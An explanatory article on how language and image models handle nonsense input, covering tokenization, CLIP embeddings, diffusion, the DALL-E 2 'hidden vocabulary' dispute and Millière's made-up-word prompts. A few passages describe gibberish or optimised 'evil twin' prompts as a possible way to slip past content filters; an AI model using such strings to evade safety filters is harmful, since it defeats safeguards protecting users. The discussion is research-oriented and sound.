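# How language and vision models respond to nonsense and gibberish

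## What counts as nonsense input, and how a model turns it into numbers

Neural language and vision models are programs that learn from large collections of text and pictures. Some continue a text, some match pictures with descriptions, and some draw a picture from a description. Their input is usually meaningful, but they also accept invented words, letters typed at random and images of pure noise. Given a nonsense string, a language model continues it with more text, and an image generator draws a picture. Occasionally the pictures for a string are surprisingly consistent. In the best-known case, the image generator DALL-E 2 produced birds for "Apoploe vesrreaitais".

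Invented words have no dictionary entry, so they help researchers separate what a model has learned about particular words from what it has learned about spelling and grammar. Nonsense input also raises a security concern. Melamed and McCabe (2023) warn in *Prompts have evil twins* that unreadable prompts might slip past safety filters. Both the research use and the security risk depend on whether the model's outputs follow a pattern and, if they do, on what produces it.

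### Five kinds of nonsense

A pseudoword is an invented string that follows the spelling patterns of a language but has no established meaning, such as "flought" in *Signal in Noise* (Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues, 2022). Researchers usually get pseudowords from software or existing lists rather than inventing them by hand. Many use Wuggy, a program that takes a real word and generates strings with the same length and similar letter statistics. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) took its pseudowords from a database of 358,534 one-syllable English ones.

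Random strings, such as "xqvzkt", also lack the spelling patterns of real words. A program draws the characters without regard to whether the result is pronounceable. There is no sharp line between random strings and pseudowords, because people judge how word-like a string is by degrees. A random draw also occasionally spells a real word, as happened in Chu and colleagues' sample.

Jabberwocky text, named after Lewis Carroll's poem, keeps real grammar and function words ("he", "a", "the") but replaces the content words with invented ones. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, use the sentence "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". A reader can still tell from the word order and the "-ed" ending that somebody did something to a zawk, without knowing what a zawk is. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*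 (2026) isolates this structure using 750 ordinary sentences. The Jabberwocky version of each sentence keeps the structure but not the word meanings. A shuffled list of the original content words keeps the meanings but not the structure, and a shuffled list of pseudowords keeps neither.

Optimised gibberish is made by a program that tries different tokens (the units into which a model cuts text) until it finds a sequence that makes the model produce a chosen output. For example, Melamed and McCabe's "evil twins" are prompts that people cannot read but that elicit much the same behaviour from a language model as a given readable prompt. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) traces the technique to work from 2019 and 2020. Unlike the other kinds of nonsense input, these strings are selected because they have an effect on the model.

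Images can be nonsense too. A square of randomly coloured pixels, like the static on an old television, depicts nothing.

An input is "meaningless" when no community of speakers or viewers has settled on a meaning for it. This can change, and Chu and colleagues point out that "cyberspace" was a pseudoword before the internet. A meaningless string can still carry statistical cues. English words that begin with "gl-" often have to do with shining ("glitter", "glow"), so an invented word with the same beginning suggests light whether or not its inventor intended it to. According to Chu and colleagues, even random strings contain "primitive information" in their mix of characters, though they lack meaning. A model could therefore respond to nonsense systematically by using these cues.

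### From letters to tokens

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, describe earlier translation models that used a fixed list of typically 30,000 to 50,000 words. These models had no representation for a word outside the list, and the usual remedy was to look it up in a separate dictionary. Sennrich and colleagues fixed this problem with byte-pair encoding, a procedure they adapted from data compression.

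The procedure starts by splitting every word of a training text into single characters, plus a mark for the end of the word. It then counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats both steps for a fixed number of merges. In Sennrich and colleagues' toy example, the text consists of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", and the merged symbols include "low" and a word-final "er". The procedure can therefore split "lower", which does not occur in the text, into "low" and "er".

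A tokenizer splits an invented word in the same way. If the word's longer stretches match no learned merge, it ends up as shorter pieces, or at worst as single characters. Sennrich and colleagues note one exception, for symbols missing from the vocabulary, which are mostly unknown characters. Tokenizers that start from bytes instead of characters can encode those too.

Frequency alone decides where the cuts fall, and the result can look odd to a linguist. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, give the splits that GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, makes in three words that share the shining "gl-":

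| Word | Tokens in GPT-4o | What happens to "gl-" |
|---|---|---|
| glass | glass | disappears inside a whole word |
| glitter | gl + itter | survives as a unit |
| glisten | g + listen | breaks apart |

The tokenizer has even produced an unrelated English word, "glisten". Pseudowords vary just as much in whether their pieces mean anything. In the same study, the Italian pseudoword "mesetta" becomes "mes" and "etta", a real Italian diminutive ending, while "silargloipe" becomes "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which means much in Italian.

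Other designs avoid this single, all-or-nothing cut. CharacterBERT, the model that Chu and colleagues studied, runs a small network over the characters of a word and produces one vector for the whole of it, so that a random string needs no dividing into subwords. FastText, an older and much simpler model, goes further in the other direction and uses every piece at once. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, add boundary marks to a word and then extract all overlapping letter groups of three to six characters. For "where", the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists the groups of three as "<wh", "whe", "her", "ere" and "re>". Each group g has a learned vector z(g), and the vector of the word w is their sum:

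v(w) = Σ z(g), over all letter groups g in w

A word from the training text also adds its own vector to the sum. A pseudoword has no such vector, so its sum includes only its letter groups. The group "<gl" is in the sums for "glass", "glitter" and "glisten", so all three words contain the cue that GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps in only one of them. An unfamiliar group doesn't cause a failure, because the hashing rule that Bojanowski and colleagues use to save memory assigns any sequence of characters to one of two million numbered slots.

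### From tokens to an embedding

A transformer, the current kind of language model, has a table with one vector for each token. Each vector is typically a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers adjusted during training. The program looks up the vectors for the input tokens and adds information about their order. At this point "glisten" is a vector for "g" followed by a vector for "listen", whose values come mostly from training on texts about hearing.

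The attention layers then let the vectors influence one another. Each token's vector gives rise to three others by matrix multiplication: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query of one token with the keys of the tokens available to it, converts the resulting scores into weights, and replaces the token's vector with one that includes the weighted mix of values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d for the length of a key, the operation is

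Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The softmax function turns any list of scores s₁, s₂, … into positive shares that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Attention weights always add up to one, even when every token scores poorly, so the model cannot give all of them zero weight. Over many layers, context reshapes each token's vector. In Jabberwocky text, this is how "he" and "-ed" can affect the vector of an invented verb between them.

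The final output is an embedding, the vector that represents the input. Text encoders, the parts of models that turn strings into embeddings, differ in how they extract this vector. The text encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, places a marker at the end of the text and uses the top-layer vector at that marker to represent the whole string.

To compare two embeddings a and b, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

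cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For a = (1, 2) and b = (2, 1), this gives 4 / (√5 · √5) = 0.8. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, perpendicular vectors score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. Any two nonzero vectors have a cosine similarity, so every random string has a nearest English word. The raw score is also hard to interpret, because a model's embeddings can share a mean direction that raises the similarity of unrelated inputs.

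### How CLIP ties text to pictures

Several image generators rely on CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained to produce similar embeddings for a picture and its caption. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports a training set of 400 million image and text pairs from the internet. Each training batch contains N = 32,768 pairs. The program computes the cosine similarity of every picture in the batch with every caption, which gives N × N values, only N of them for real pairs. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the real pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched pairs, of which there are more than a billion per batch.

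For each picture, the program multiplies the picture's similarities to all captions in the batch by a learned factor, again uses the softmax function to turn them into shares, and adjusts the encoders to increase the true caption's share. It does the same for each caption across all pictures. Every caption in the batch has exactly one right picture. If the web supplied a garbled caption, it would have a right picture too, and training would pull the two together. The encoders get no example from which they could learn that a text matches nothing.

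The same holds when people use CLIP to classify images. CLIP assigns the labels a user supplies probabilities that add up to one. Suppose that a picture of static has a cosine similarity of 0.21 with "a bird" and 0.19 with "a car". CLIP multiplies these values by a scaling factor of up to 100. At 100, the scores are 21 and 19, and the softmax function gives "a bird" a probability of 88%, which looks confident even though both labels match the picture poorly and almost equally.

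Small differences in output need not come from meaning, either. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025) compares how several versions of CLIP ranked roughly a million video stills for 190 search queries, before and after small edits to the queries. Even changes of punctuation, such as a full stop at the end of a query, altered which images ranked highest. Since an edit that preserves the meaning of a sensible query can change the results, a difference in output between two nonsense strings is weak evidence that either string means something.

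### From an embedding to a picture or a sentence

DALL-E 2 turns text into pictures in two stages, which Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, set out. A network that they call the prior receives the caption and its CLIP text embedding and generates a plausible CLIP *image* embedding. A second network, the decoder, then generates a picture to fit that embedding. It is a diffusion model: it begins with random noise and removes a little of it at each step, and the embedding steers each step. With y for the caption, z for the image embedding and x for the picture, the two stages multiply:

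P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) · P(z | y)

Stable Diffusion, another widely used generator, uses the text at more points. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), and its text encoder is typically CLIP's, according to *Attend-and-Excite* (2023). The denoising network has attention layers that take their queries from the half-finished picture and their keys and values from the encoded prompt. At every step, each region of the picture therefore receives a weighted mix of the prompt's token vectors, even if the prompt is gibberish.

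Ramesh and colleagues also trained their decoder to work with missing text by blanking out the CLIP embedding 10% of the time and dropping the caption 50% of the time. They did this to enable guidance, a technique that compares the model's predictions with and without the conditioning information and exaggerates the difference, which usually improves picture quality. As a result, the generator can draw a picture from no description at all, and guidance can amplify any small effect a meaningless string has on the prediction.

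A language model produces words instead of pixels, but the last step is similar. The program uses the final vector at the last position of the text to compute a score for each token in the vocabulary, then applies the softmax function to turn those scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs again. Developers can train a model to reply that it does not recognise a word, but the model still processes the nonsense and generates that reply through the same procedure.

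No step between input and output checks whether the input means anything. The tokenizer splits any string into pieces, the embedding table supplies a vector for each piece, attention weights always add up to one, and the final stage always produces an image or a probability for each token. Because the model produces an output whether or not it has extracted any meaning, getting an output isn't evidence either way. The birds that DALL-E 2 drew are evidence of meaning only if it keeps drawing them for that string and not for comparable ones.

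There are four explanations for cases where a pattern does seem to exist. The first is that training has given the model a hidden vocabulary, in which certain strings that look like gibberish to people have stable meanings. The second is that nonsense gets its meaning from real words that share some of its tokens or letter groups. The third is sound symbolism, the tendency for certain speech sounds, or the letters that spell them, to go with certain meanings. *Kiki or Bouba?* (2023) looks for this in CLIP and Stable Diffusion, using invented words like those in its title. The fourth is that the model falls back on a default response, which it tends to produce whenever its input contains little it can use.

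## The claim that an image generator has a hidden vocabulary

*Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* (2022), by Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis of the University of Texas at Austin, introduced the hidden-vocabulary explanation. DALL-E 2 was known to be poor at lettering, and prompts such as "An image of the word airplane" often led to pictures of gibberish text. When Daras and Dimakis used such gibberish as a prompt, DALL-E 2 frequently drew airplanes. They concluded that the lettering was not random and that the model seemed to have developed its own vocabulary, some of which people could learn and use.

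### From garbled lettering to prompts

Daras and Dimakis could prompt DALL-E 2 and look at the pictures, but they could not inspect the model. To find a string for vegetables, they first gave the model a caption that calls for writing, such as "A book that has the word vegetables written on it" or "Two people talking about vegetables, with subtitles". They then transcribed the letters in the resulting picture and used some or all of them as a new prompt. If the new pictures had a consistent subject, they took that subject to be the meaning of the string. Many of the drawn characters were distorted, according to *DALL·E 2's Emergent Vocabulary*, a summary in the newsletter The Batch, so transcribing them took some interpretation.

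Most of the argument rests on four strings:

| String | Caption behind the original picture | What the string produced | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicootes | Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles | Vegetables | No figure |
| Apoploe vesrreaitais | The same caption | Birds, sometimes flying insects | No figure, but "much more robust" than the next string |
| Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons | The same caption, in a repeat of the experiment | Bugs or pests, otherwise mostly other animals | About half of the images |
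| Wa ch zod ahaakes rea | Two whales talking about food, with subtitles | Seafood | No figure |

If these strings were words, they should also behave like words inside longer prompts, so Daras and Dimakis put the bird string into prompts that asked for a particular style. "An image of a cartoon apoploe vesrreaitais" gave cartoon birds. They also joined two strings with an English verb, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais eating Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons" gave birds eating bugs, but only in some of the images. These results are the best evidence for a vocabulary, together with the vegetables and seafood, which match the captions that the strings came from. The strings seem to have meanings, to keep them in new contexts, and to appear in pictures on the right subject.

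The combined prompt is the most striking of these results, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it contains the ordinary English word "eating". A bird shown eating is often eating an insect or a worm, so DALL-E 2 might have drawn much the same scene if the second string had been any other run of letters. Ruling this out would require replacing the "Contarra" string with random strings of similar length and counting how often bugs appear. Daras and Dimakis do not report such a comparison.

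The style prompts also turned some of the birds into flying insects. Daras and Dimakis therefore describe the concept that survives across styles as "something that flies". This description fits more of the pictures, but it is less precise than "birds" and overlaps with the supposed meaning of the "Contarra" string. The string does tend to produce flying things, but English speakers would not accept "bird" as a word if it meant birds in one style and insects in another.

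Another problem is that "Apoploe vesrreaitais", the string with the most stable results, produces pictures of birds, which its caption didn't mention. Daras and Dimakis suggest that the farmers may be talking about birds that interfere with their vegetables. But the farmers could equally have been talking about rain, tractors or rabbits, so the birds are weak evidence that the lettering reflects what the picture is about. "Vicootes" and the whales' seafood are better evidence, but Daras and Dimakis give no success rate for either.

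Even the exact strings are a little uncertain. Daras and Dimakis give the whales' text as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", or at least something close to it, but their project page has the shorter "Wa ch zod rea". The bird string also appears there in two spellings, one ending in "-tais" and the other in "-tars", and both supposedly produce birds. Unless the second spelling is a typing error, a small change left the meaning intact. But The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* (2022) reports that removing single characters from gibberish words seemed to corrupt the images in very specific ways.

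Daras and Dimakis acknowledge that some of the transcribed text produced random images when they fed it back to the model, and that robust strings were "challenging" to find and took a lot of experimentation. They chose words from the lettering, tried different outputs and kept what worked. They don't say how many strings they discarded, and anyone who tries enough strings will find a few that look consistent by luck.

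### Why a vector near "bird" is not yet a word for birds

Daras and Dimakis offer a conjecture about the mechanism that is more modest than their title. They suspect that their strings are adversarial examples for CLIP's text encoder. An adversarial example is an input that leads a model to a result no person would expect from it, such as a picture of static that a classifier labels "bird". On this view, the encoder happens to give "Apoploe vesrreaitais" an embedding close to that of "bird". With E(s) for the embedding of a string s, the conjecture is that

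cos(E("Apoploe vesrreaitais"), E("bird"))

is high, and presumably higher than the same string's similarity to "fish" or "car". The rest of DALL-E 2 would then do its ordinary work and draw a bird.

This conjecture would explain the birds without a hidden vocabulary. It requires only that the encoder place one string near "bird". Since the encoder has to place every string somewhere, some gibberish will probably end up there even if training never linked that gibberish with birds. If the model had a word for birds, one would expect it to have learned a link between that string and birds, to use the string again when it draws writing about birds, and to combine it with other words, none of which the conjecture implies.

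The two views therefore lead to different predictions about what would happen if someone asked DALL-E 2 for a hundred subtitled pictures of people talking about birds. If "Apoploe" is the model's word for birds, it should appear in the subtitles repeatedly, but if it is an adversarial example, there is no reason to expect it more than once.

Daras and Dimakis could not test the conjecture directly because they had no access to the embeddings. They recommend "white box" methods, in which researchers use a model's internal values to search for such strings. They also ask whether Imagen, a Google image generator, has a similar vocabulary. Imagen's text encoder learned from text alone, unlike CLIP, which learned from pairs of pictures and captions, so a string that works because of a quirk in CLIP should not work in Imagen.

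The conjecture explains how a string could produce images of vegetables, but not why that string would appear in a picture about vegetables. DALL-E 2 may have misspelled the word in the caption, and the encoder may have recognised the misspelling. "Vicootes" starts with the same letter as "vegetables" and ends with the same two letters. Daras and Dimakis considered whether some of their strings were misspellings of words in other languages, but found no examples.

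### Objections and replies

The claim first spread on Twitter at the end of May 2022, presented as the discovery that DALL-E 2 had a "secret language". Some of the press coverage was more confident than the paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 develops a hidden vocabulary* describes the evidence as "numerous experiments", whereas Daras and Dimakis call their work "a very preliminary study". Few people could check the claim because OpenAI had given only a limited number of users access to the model.

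Benjamin Hilton, then a research analyst at the London-based non-profit 80,000 Hours, answered Daras in his own Twitter thread. In his main counterexample, described in Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*, he added "3D render" to a prompt associated with bugs, and DALL-E 2 drew undersea creatures and rocks. A change of style should not affect what a word refers to, since a 3D render of a beetle still shows a beetle. Hilton's "best guess" was "random chance" rather than a hidden vocabulary, a suspicion The Independent also reported.

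Hilton's test counts against a vocabulary in which strings keep their meanings. But it targets the weaker part of the evidence, because Daras and Dimakis had themselves reported that the "Contarra" string failed about half the time. The bird string, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", was much more reliable. According to Vice, it always generated birds, at least when used by itself, which would be very surprising if each picture were a separate accident. Chance can still explain why this string, rather than another, came to produce birds. Hilton also allowed for a less accidental explanation, that the string looks like the two-part Latin name of a species. On that view, its parts get their meaning from their resemblance to real names.

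The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach raised a different objection in a thread of 31 May 2022. He accepted that the string produced birds and wrote that this was "not a hoax", but rejected the connection with the lettering (Bach, 2022). In his view, DALL-E 2 pieces together letters and parts of letters into text that only loosely resembles what the caption asks for. He added that the strings are inconsistent: "You get different 'secret words' every time." A random string can still map to a consistent region of the embedding space, and the model then draws a consistent picture for it.

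If Bach is right that the strings change, this is the most damaging objection to the claim of a hidden vocabulary, because a word that the model never uses again is hardly part of its vocabulary. But the objection is compatible with the adversarial conjecture, and Bach's explanation of the birds is close to the one Daras and Dimakis propose. Neither his thread nor their paper gives counts, which weakens both. He also describes image generation as maximizing the similarity between picture and text, which is not quite how DALL-E 2's decoder works, but his objection doesn't depend on this.

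The Conversation also noted that individual gibberish words did not necessarily combine into coherent compound images, although they should if the generator had a hidden language. This fits Daras and Dimakis's report that only some of their images showed birds eating bugs. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. Daras and Dimakis present the successes as a sign that the words can be combined, while The Conversation treats the failures as a reason to doubt that there is a language at all.

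In response, Daras and Dimakis conceded the point about reliability. They thank people on Twitter for constructive feedback, and in discussing their paper's limitations they report how often the "Contarra" string fails and how hard it is to find others. But they argue that the finding matters even if only a few strings work, because a gibberish prompt with the same effect as a forbidden word could get past a content filter that looks for such words. They add that unpredictable behaviour on rare inputs is a concern for some applications. This defence is reasonable, but it no longer depends on the model having a vocabulary, since an accidental string would get past a filter just as well as a word. The four harmless examples also don't show that anyone could use this method to find a string for forbidden content.

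The paper's title refers to a "hidden vocabulary", which is more cautious than the talk of a "secret language" on Twitter. Daras and Dimakis kept the title when they presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later in 2022. Calling the strings a vocabulary implies that they have stable meanings, which Hilton disputed, but not that they have a grammar. The project page, however, also refers to "the DALLE-2 language". Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, considered even "hidden vocabulary" potentially misleading and thought it unclear how robust the associations were.

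### Has anyone repeated the procedure?

No published study appears to have repeated the full procedure on a later generator, with captions chosen in advance, every transcribed string fed back, and the results counted. The closest is probably Firsanova's *What do text-to-image models know about the languages of the world?* (2023), which examines the "so-called hidden vocabulary" from the perspective of linguistics and semiotics, the study of signs. Firsanova is interested in cases where a picture of an animal includes lettering that resembles the name of its species in some natural language. She generated and compared images, and released the prompts and pictures. Her abstract gives no figure for how often feeding a string back produces the subject of its original picture.

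Simonen, Kiviniemi and Oppenlaender (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, systematically studied unknown terms in the image generator Midjourney. They looked for prompts that trigger "default images", which closely resemble each other across many unrelated prompts. They did not look for meanings in the model's lettering.

Weaviate's blog post *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* includes an anecdote about DALL-E 3, the successor to DALL-E 2. A user tried the farmers' caption on the newly released model, asking for English subtitles, but the model still drew gibberish. The user then prompted it with "cagama gur gerano", got "a fantasy creature", and declared that the secret language "works". The post contains no failed attempts, repeated trials or comparison strings. The result also fits the original claim poorly, because the caption was about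 vegetables and a fantasy creature is a natural thing to draw for any invented name.

Newer systems can still produce garbled lettering, so the experiment remains possible in principle. In August 2025, Language Log's *More on GPT-5 pseudo-text in graphics* showed a picture of a stack of books that its author had requested through GPT-5, a later OpenAI model. One book's label was in "some alien non-alphabet", so nobody could have typed it back in as a prompt.

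## The claim that nonsense words borrow meaning from pieces of real words

A quirk of CLIP's text encoder would not by itself explain why "Apoploe vesrreaitais" ended up near birds in particular. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Raphaël Millière of Columbia University suggests that the reason may be, at least in part, that the string shares opening tokens with the scientific names of two bird families after CLIP's tokenizer splits them up. The families are Apodidae (swifts) and Ploceidae (weaver birds), and "Apoploe" combines the "apo" of the first with the "plo" of the second. On this view, DALL-E 2 responds to fragments of scientific names rather than to a secret word for birds.

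Tokenization makes the idea more plausible, because a fragment's vector depends on the words that the tokenizer breaks up. A common word such as "apology" may well have its own token, and if so, captions about apologies contribute nothing to the vector for "apo". The vector would then depend on rarer words, which include many Latin species names, and these often appear with photographs.

But this explanation came after the pictures. "Apo" also begins "apostle", so the same reasoning could have explained pictures of saints. Almost any string shares a token with some real word, so finding a match afterwards is weak evidence. A stronger test would be to choose a concept first, build a string from pieces of related words, and then see what the model draws.

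### Strings built to order

Millière builds nonsense words from pieces of real ones in two ways. The first, which he calls macaronic prompting after an old term for text that mixes languages, joins pieces of a word's translations. "Birds" is "Vögel" in German, "uccelli" in Italian, "oiseaux" in French and "pájaros" in Spanish. Joining "ucc", "oise", "gel" and "jaros" gives "uccoisegeljaros", for which DALL-E 2 drew birds. The same method produced "insekafetti" for bugs, "coniglapkaninc" for rabbits and "avflugzereo" for planes. It also works within a single language, as in "a very happeerful person", although an English speaker can guess what that word means.

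The method relies on training captions in several languages. If the model has linked pieces of "uccelli" and "oiseaux" to the same kind of picture, those pieces should reinforce one another when combined, even though no caption contained the whole string.

The second construction, evocative prompting, uses strings that look like members of some category, even if they contain no recognisable piece of any particular word. Two invented words with Latin endings look like a species name, and image generators draw an organism for them. Millière reports similar success with invented drug names, such as "vacyloraxin", and with invented place names. "Woldenbüchel" produced images of a German or Austrian village, and "Valtorigiano" produced images of an old Italian town.

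The two methods can also be combined. "Cutiosus adorablensis" has English pieces and Latin endings, and DALL-E 2 drew cute mammals for it. It drew aquatic animals for "watosus swimensis" and flying insects for "flyosus wingensis". "Apoploe vesrreaitais" may work in a similar way. Hilton had already noted that it looks like a species name, which might be enough to make DALL-E 2 draw an animal, and the shared tokens could narrow that down to a bird.

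The two constructions overlap. A Latin ending such as "-ensis" is also a piece of real words, and "walbotricypofen", another of the invented drugs, ends like "ibuprofen". They differ mostly in that a macaronic piece comes from a few words with one meaning, while an evocative piece comes from many words that share only a category. This would explain why Millière finds evocative prompts vaguer and harder to control. Both constructions depend on real words for their meaning, which distinguishes his account from sound symbolism.

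These strings are better evidence than the Apodidae explanation because Millière chose the target before seeing the pictures. He also says he did not hand-pick the sample images for most of his hybrids. However, he doesn't say how many hybrids he tried before choosing the ones he published, what share of the pictures showed the target, or what DALL-E 2 drew for comparable strings without those pieces of real words. He calls the experiments preliminary.

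### Mushrooms and houses

Some of the strings failed when Millière tried them on DALL-E mini, a smaller and unrelated image generator despite its name.

| String | Pieces | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| maripofarterling | mariposa, farfalla, Schmetterling | Butterflies | Butterflies |
| farpapmaripterling | farfalla, papillon, mariposa, Schmetterling | Butterflies | Mushrooms |
| voiscellpajaraux | Vögel, oiseaux, uccelli, pájaros | Birds | Houses |
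| eidelucertlagarzard | Eidechse, lucertola, lagarto, lézard | Lizards | Houses |
| Beaussoncour | None (invented French place name) | A historic French town | Portraits in a 17th-century French style |

The first two rows show that small changes to a string can affect whether it works. Both strings contain pieces of the Italian, Spanish and German words for "butterfly". The one that works in both models has one more letter of "mariposa", puts that piece first, and leaves out the French "pap". Millière did not vary these differences one at a time, so any of them might explain the result.

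The houses that DALL-E mini produced for "voiscellpajaraux" looked French, and so does the string as a whole, especially because of its "-aux". Millière therefore suggests that the model may have treated the string as it would an invented French name. On that reading, the houses are a success for evocative prompting. They are a failure only if the model should respond to the local pieces, which point to birds. The same string could thus produce birds or French-looking houses, depending on whether a model gives more weight to the pieces or to the overall resemblance.

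This is a reasonable guess, but it makes the account harder to refute. Birds can be credited to the pieces and French houses to the resemblance, so only a picture of something else would count as a failure. The mushrooms are one such failure, since nothing in "farpapmaripterling" obviously suggests mushrooms and the string doesn't resemble the vocabulary of any one language. To test the two explanations separately, one would have to decide in advance which result each predicts. For instance, one could arrange the same bird pieces so that one version looks French and another looks Italian. If the resemblance matters, the buildings in the pictures should change with the spelling.

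The failures are also weak evidence about tokenization itself. DALL-E mini uses a different tokenizer, which may split the strings at different points, but it also has a different architecture (it is not a diffusion model) and different training data. Millière suspects that larger models with more data learn stronger associations between word pieces and images, since some strings worked only in DALL-E 2 and he saw no clear case of one that worked only in DALL-E mini. The two models differ in so many ways that it is impossible to tell which difference produced the mushrooms.

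Two of his observations count against a strict version of the token account. Many hybrids worked in both models, although the models' tokenizers differ. He also built "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" from arbitrary chunks, without regard to where CLIP's tokenizer splits words, yet DALL-E 2 drew birds for them just as well. Either the tokenizer happened to split these strings into useful pieces, or the effect depends on something looser than exact token matches.

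### How several pieces become one picture

Pieces of real words can have this effect only if the encoder combines them into a representation of the whole string and the generator then produces something recognisable from that representation.

CLIP's text encoder, which DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion both use, processes text from left to right, so the vector at each position can include information from earlier tokens but not later ones. Stable Diffusion pads every prompt to 77 positions with copies of the end marker. *STEDiff* (2026) reports that these markers, which come last, accumulate information from the whole prompt, and that a single one is enough to generate a picture similar to the original.

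*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) measures this by overwriting parts of the encoded prompt. Replacing the word vectors with random ones, while leaving the end markers intact, produced pictures with a similarity of 0.88 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. Replacing the end markers instead gave a similarity of only 0.60. If the same holds for nonsense, the picture for "uccoisegeljaros" depends less on the separate vectors of its pieces than on the encoder's summary of them in the end markers.

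That summary may lie somewhere between several real words. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, measured what Stable Diffusion draws from such in-between points. They took 1,000 random pairs from a list of common, easily pictured nouns and encoded each noun in the prompt "a photo of a ...". For nouns A and B they then computed the mixture

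e = r · e(A) + (1 − r) · e(B)

with the ratio r set between 0.1 and 0.9, and generated ten pictures from each mixture. To detect a noun in a picture, they computed the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the two and counted any value above 0.15 as a match. They chose this threshold because it best separated pictures paired with their own prompts from pictures paired with random ones.

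| Ratio r | Pairs with A in at least two of ten pictures | Pairs with B in at least two of ten pictures | Pairs with both nouns together in at least two of ten pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 100% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 41% | 100% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% | 62% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 47% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 27% | 26% |

At the midpoint, Stable Diffusion combined the two nouns in at least two of the ten pictures for 62% of the pairs, so the share of individual pictures that combined them could be much lower. Sometimes it put both things in one scene, such as a calf in a cave, and sometimes it merged them, as with "armour" and "spider". Closer to either end, one noun usually dominated. The figures are somewhat noisy. Since the labels A and B are arbitrary, the first and last rows should mirror each other, but the weaker noun appeared for 15% of pairs in one and 27% in the other.

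Matsuhira and colleagues then tried to generate pictures that people would find intuitive for nonwords. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with one that takes a pronunciation and places a nonword near the words it sounds like. For example, "calve", pronounced to rhyme with "have", should land between "calf" and "cave". An earlier version of the encoder always put it close to "calf", because that word was more frequent in the training captions, so they retrained the encoder on a list in which each word appeared about equally often. Fragments of ordinary text could have the same problem, with the most common source word outweighing the others.

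The new encoder produces only a single summary vector, whereas Stable Diffusion needs a vector for each of the 77 positions. To fill the gap, the program finds the k known words with the nearest summary vectors pᵢ and looks for weights αᵢ that reproduce the nonword's summary vector p as closely as possible. It then applies the same weights to the full encodings Hᵢ of those words:

p ≈ Σ αᵢ pᵢ, and H = Σ αᵢ Hᵢ

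The test used 242 English nonwords that were roughly midway between their two nearest nouns. With k = 200, the setting that converted the vectors most accurately, the pictures showed both nouns together for 62% of the nonwords, by the same two-in-ten criterion. "Broin" produced mixtures of brain and bone, and "blour" produced mixtures of flower and flour. With k = 1,000 the rate rose to 71%, but the pictures became very abstract, and Matsuhira and colleagues warn that their detector is error-prone on abstract pictures.

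They also tried to locate the blending within the encoded prompt and concluded that the start and end markers probably matter most. The end marker is a good candidate, but the start marker is not, because the encoder reads from left to right. The start marker cannot take in any of the words after it, so its vector should be the same for every prompt. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* confirms this by filling all 77 positions with the start marker's vector, which left no trace of the prompt in the pictures.

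These experiments support one part of the claim about borrowed meaning, the step from a mixed vector to a picture. They don't show that an unmodified CLIP puts "calve" between "calf" and "cave", since the researchers trained their encoder to do so. Millière's hybrids combine several words for the same thing, and the experiments suggest also testing his idea with words for different things. A hybrid of words for "butterfly" and "rabbit" should often produce a blend of the two, but if one half is much longer or more familiar, its meaning should dominate the picture.

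### Shared tokens in language models

How word pieces contribute to meaning is easier to study in language models, because researchers can ask them to judge pairs of words and look up the tokens in each. Haslett and Cai (2025), in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?*, first tested whether tokens carry any meaning to borrow. For each of 41 languages, they compared 100,000 pairs of words that share a token, such as "baton" and "bathe", with pairs that share another string of the same length, such as "baton" and "glutton", and with random pairs. They measured relatedness with older word-embedding models, which place words used in similar contexts close together. On average, words that share a token were more closely related than those in either other group.

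Some words split into misleading pieces, which the average doesn't show. The GPT tokenizers that Haslett and Cai examined split the French "lapin" (rabbit) into "lap" and "in", and "canard" (duck) into "can" and "ard", so a model trained mostly on English starts from pieces associated with sitting and tins. Millière's "coniglapkaninc" contains the same "lap". DALL-E 2 still drew rabbits, perhaps because the Italian and German pieces outweighed it, or because CLIP's tokenizer splits the string differently.

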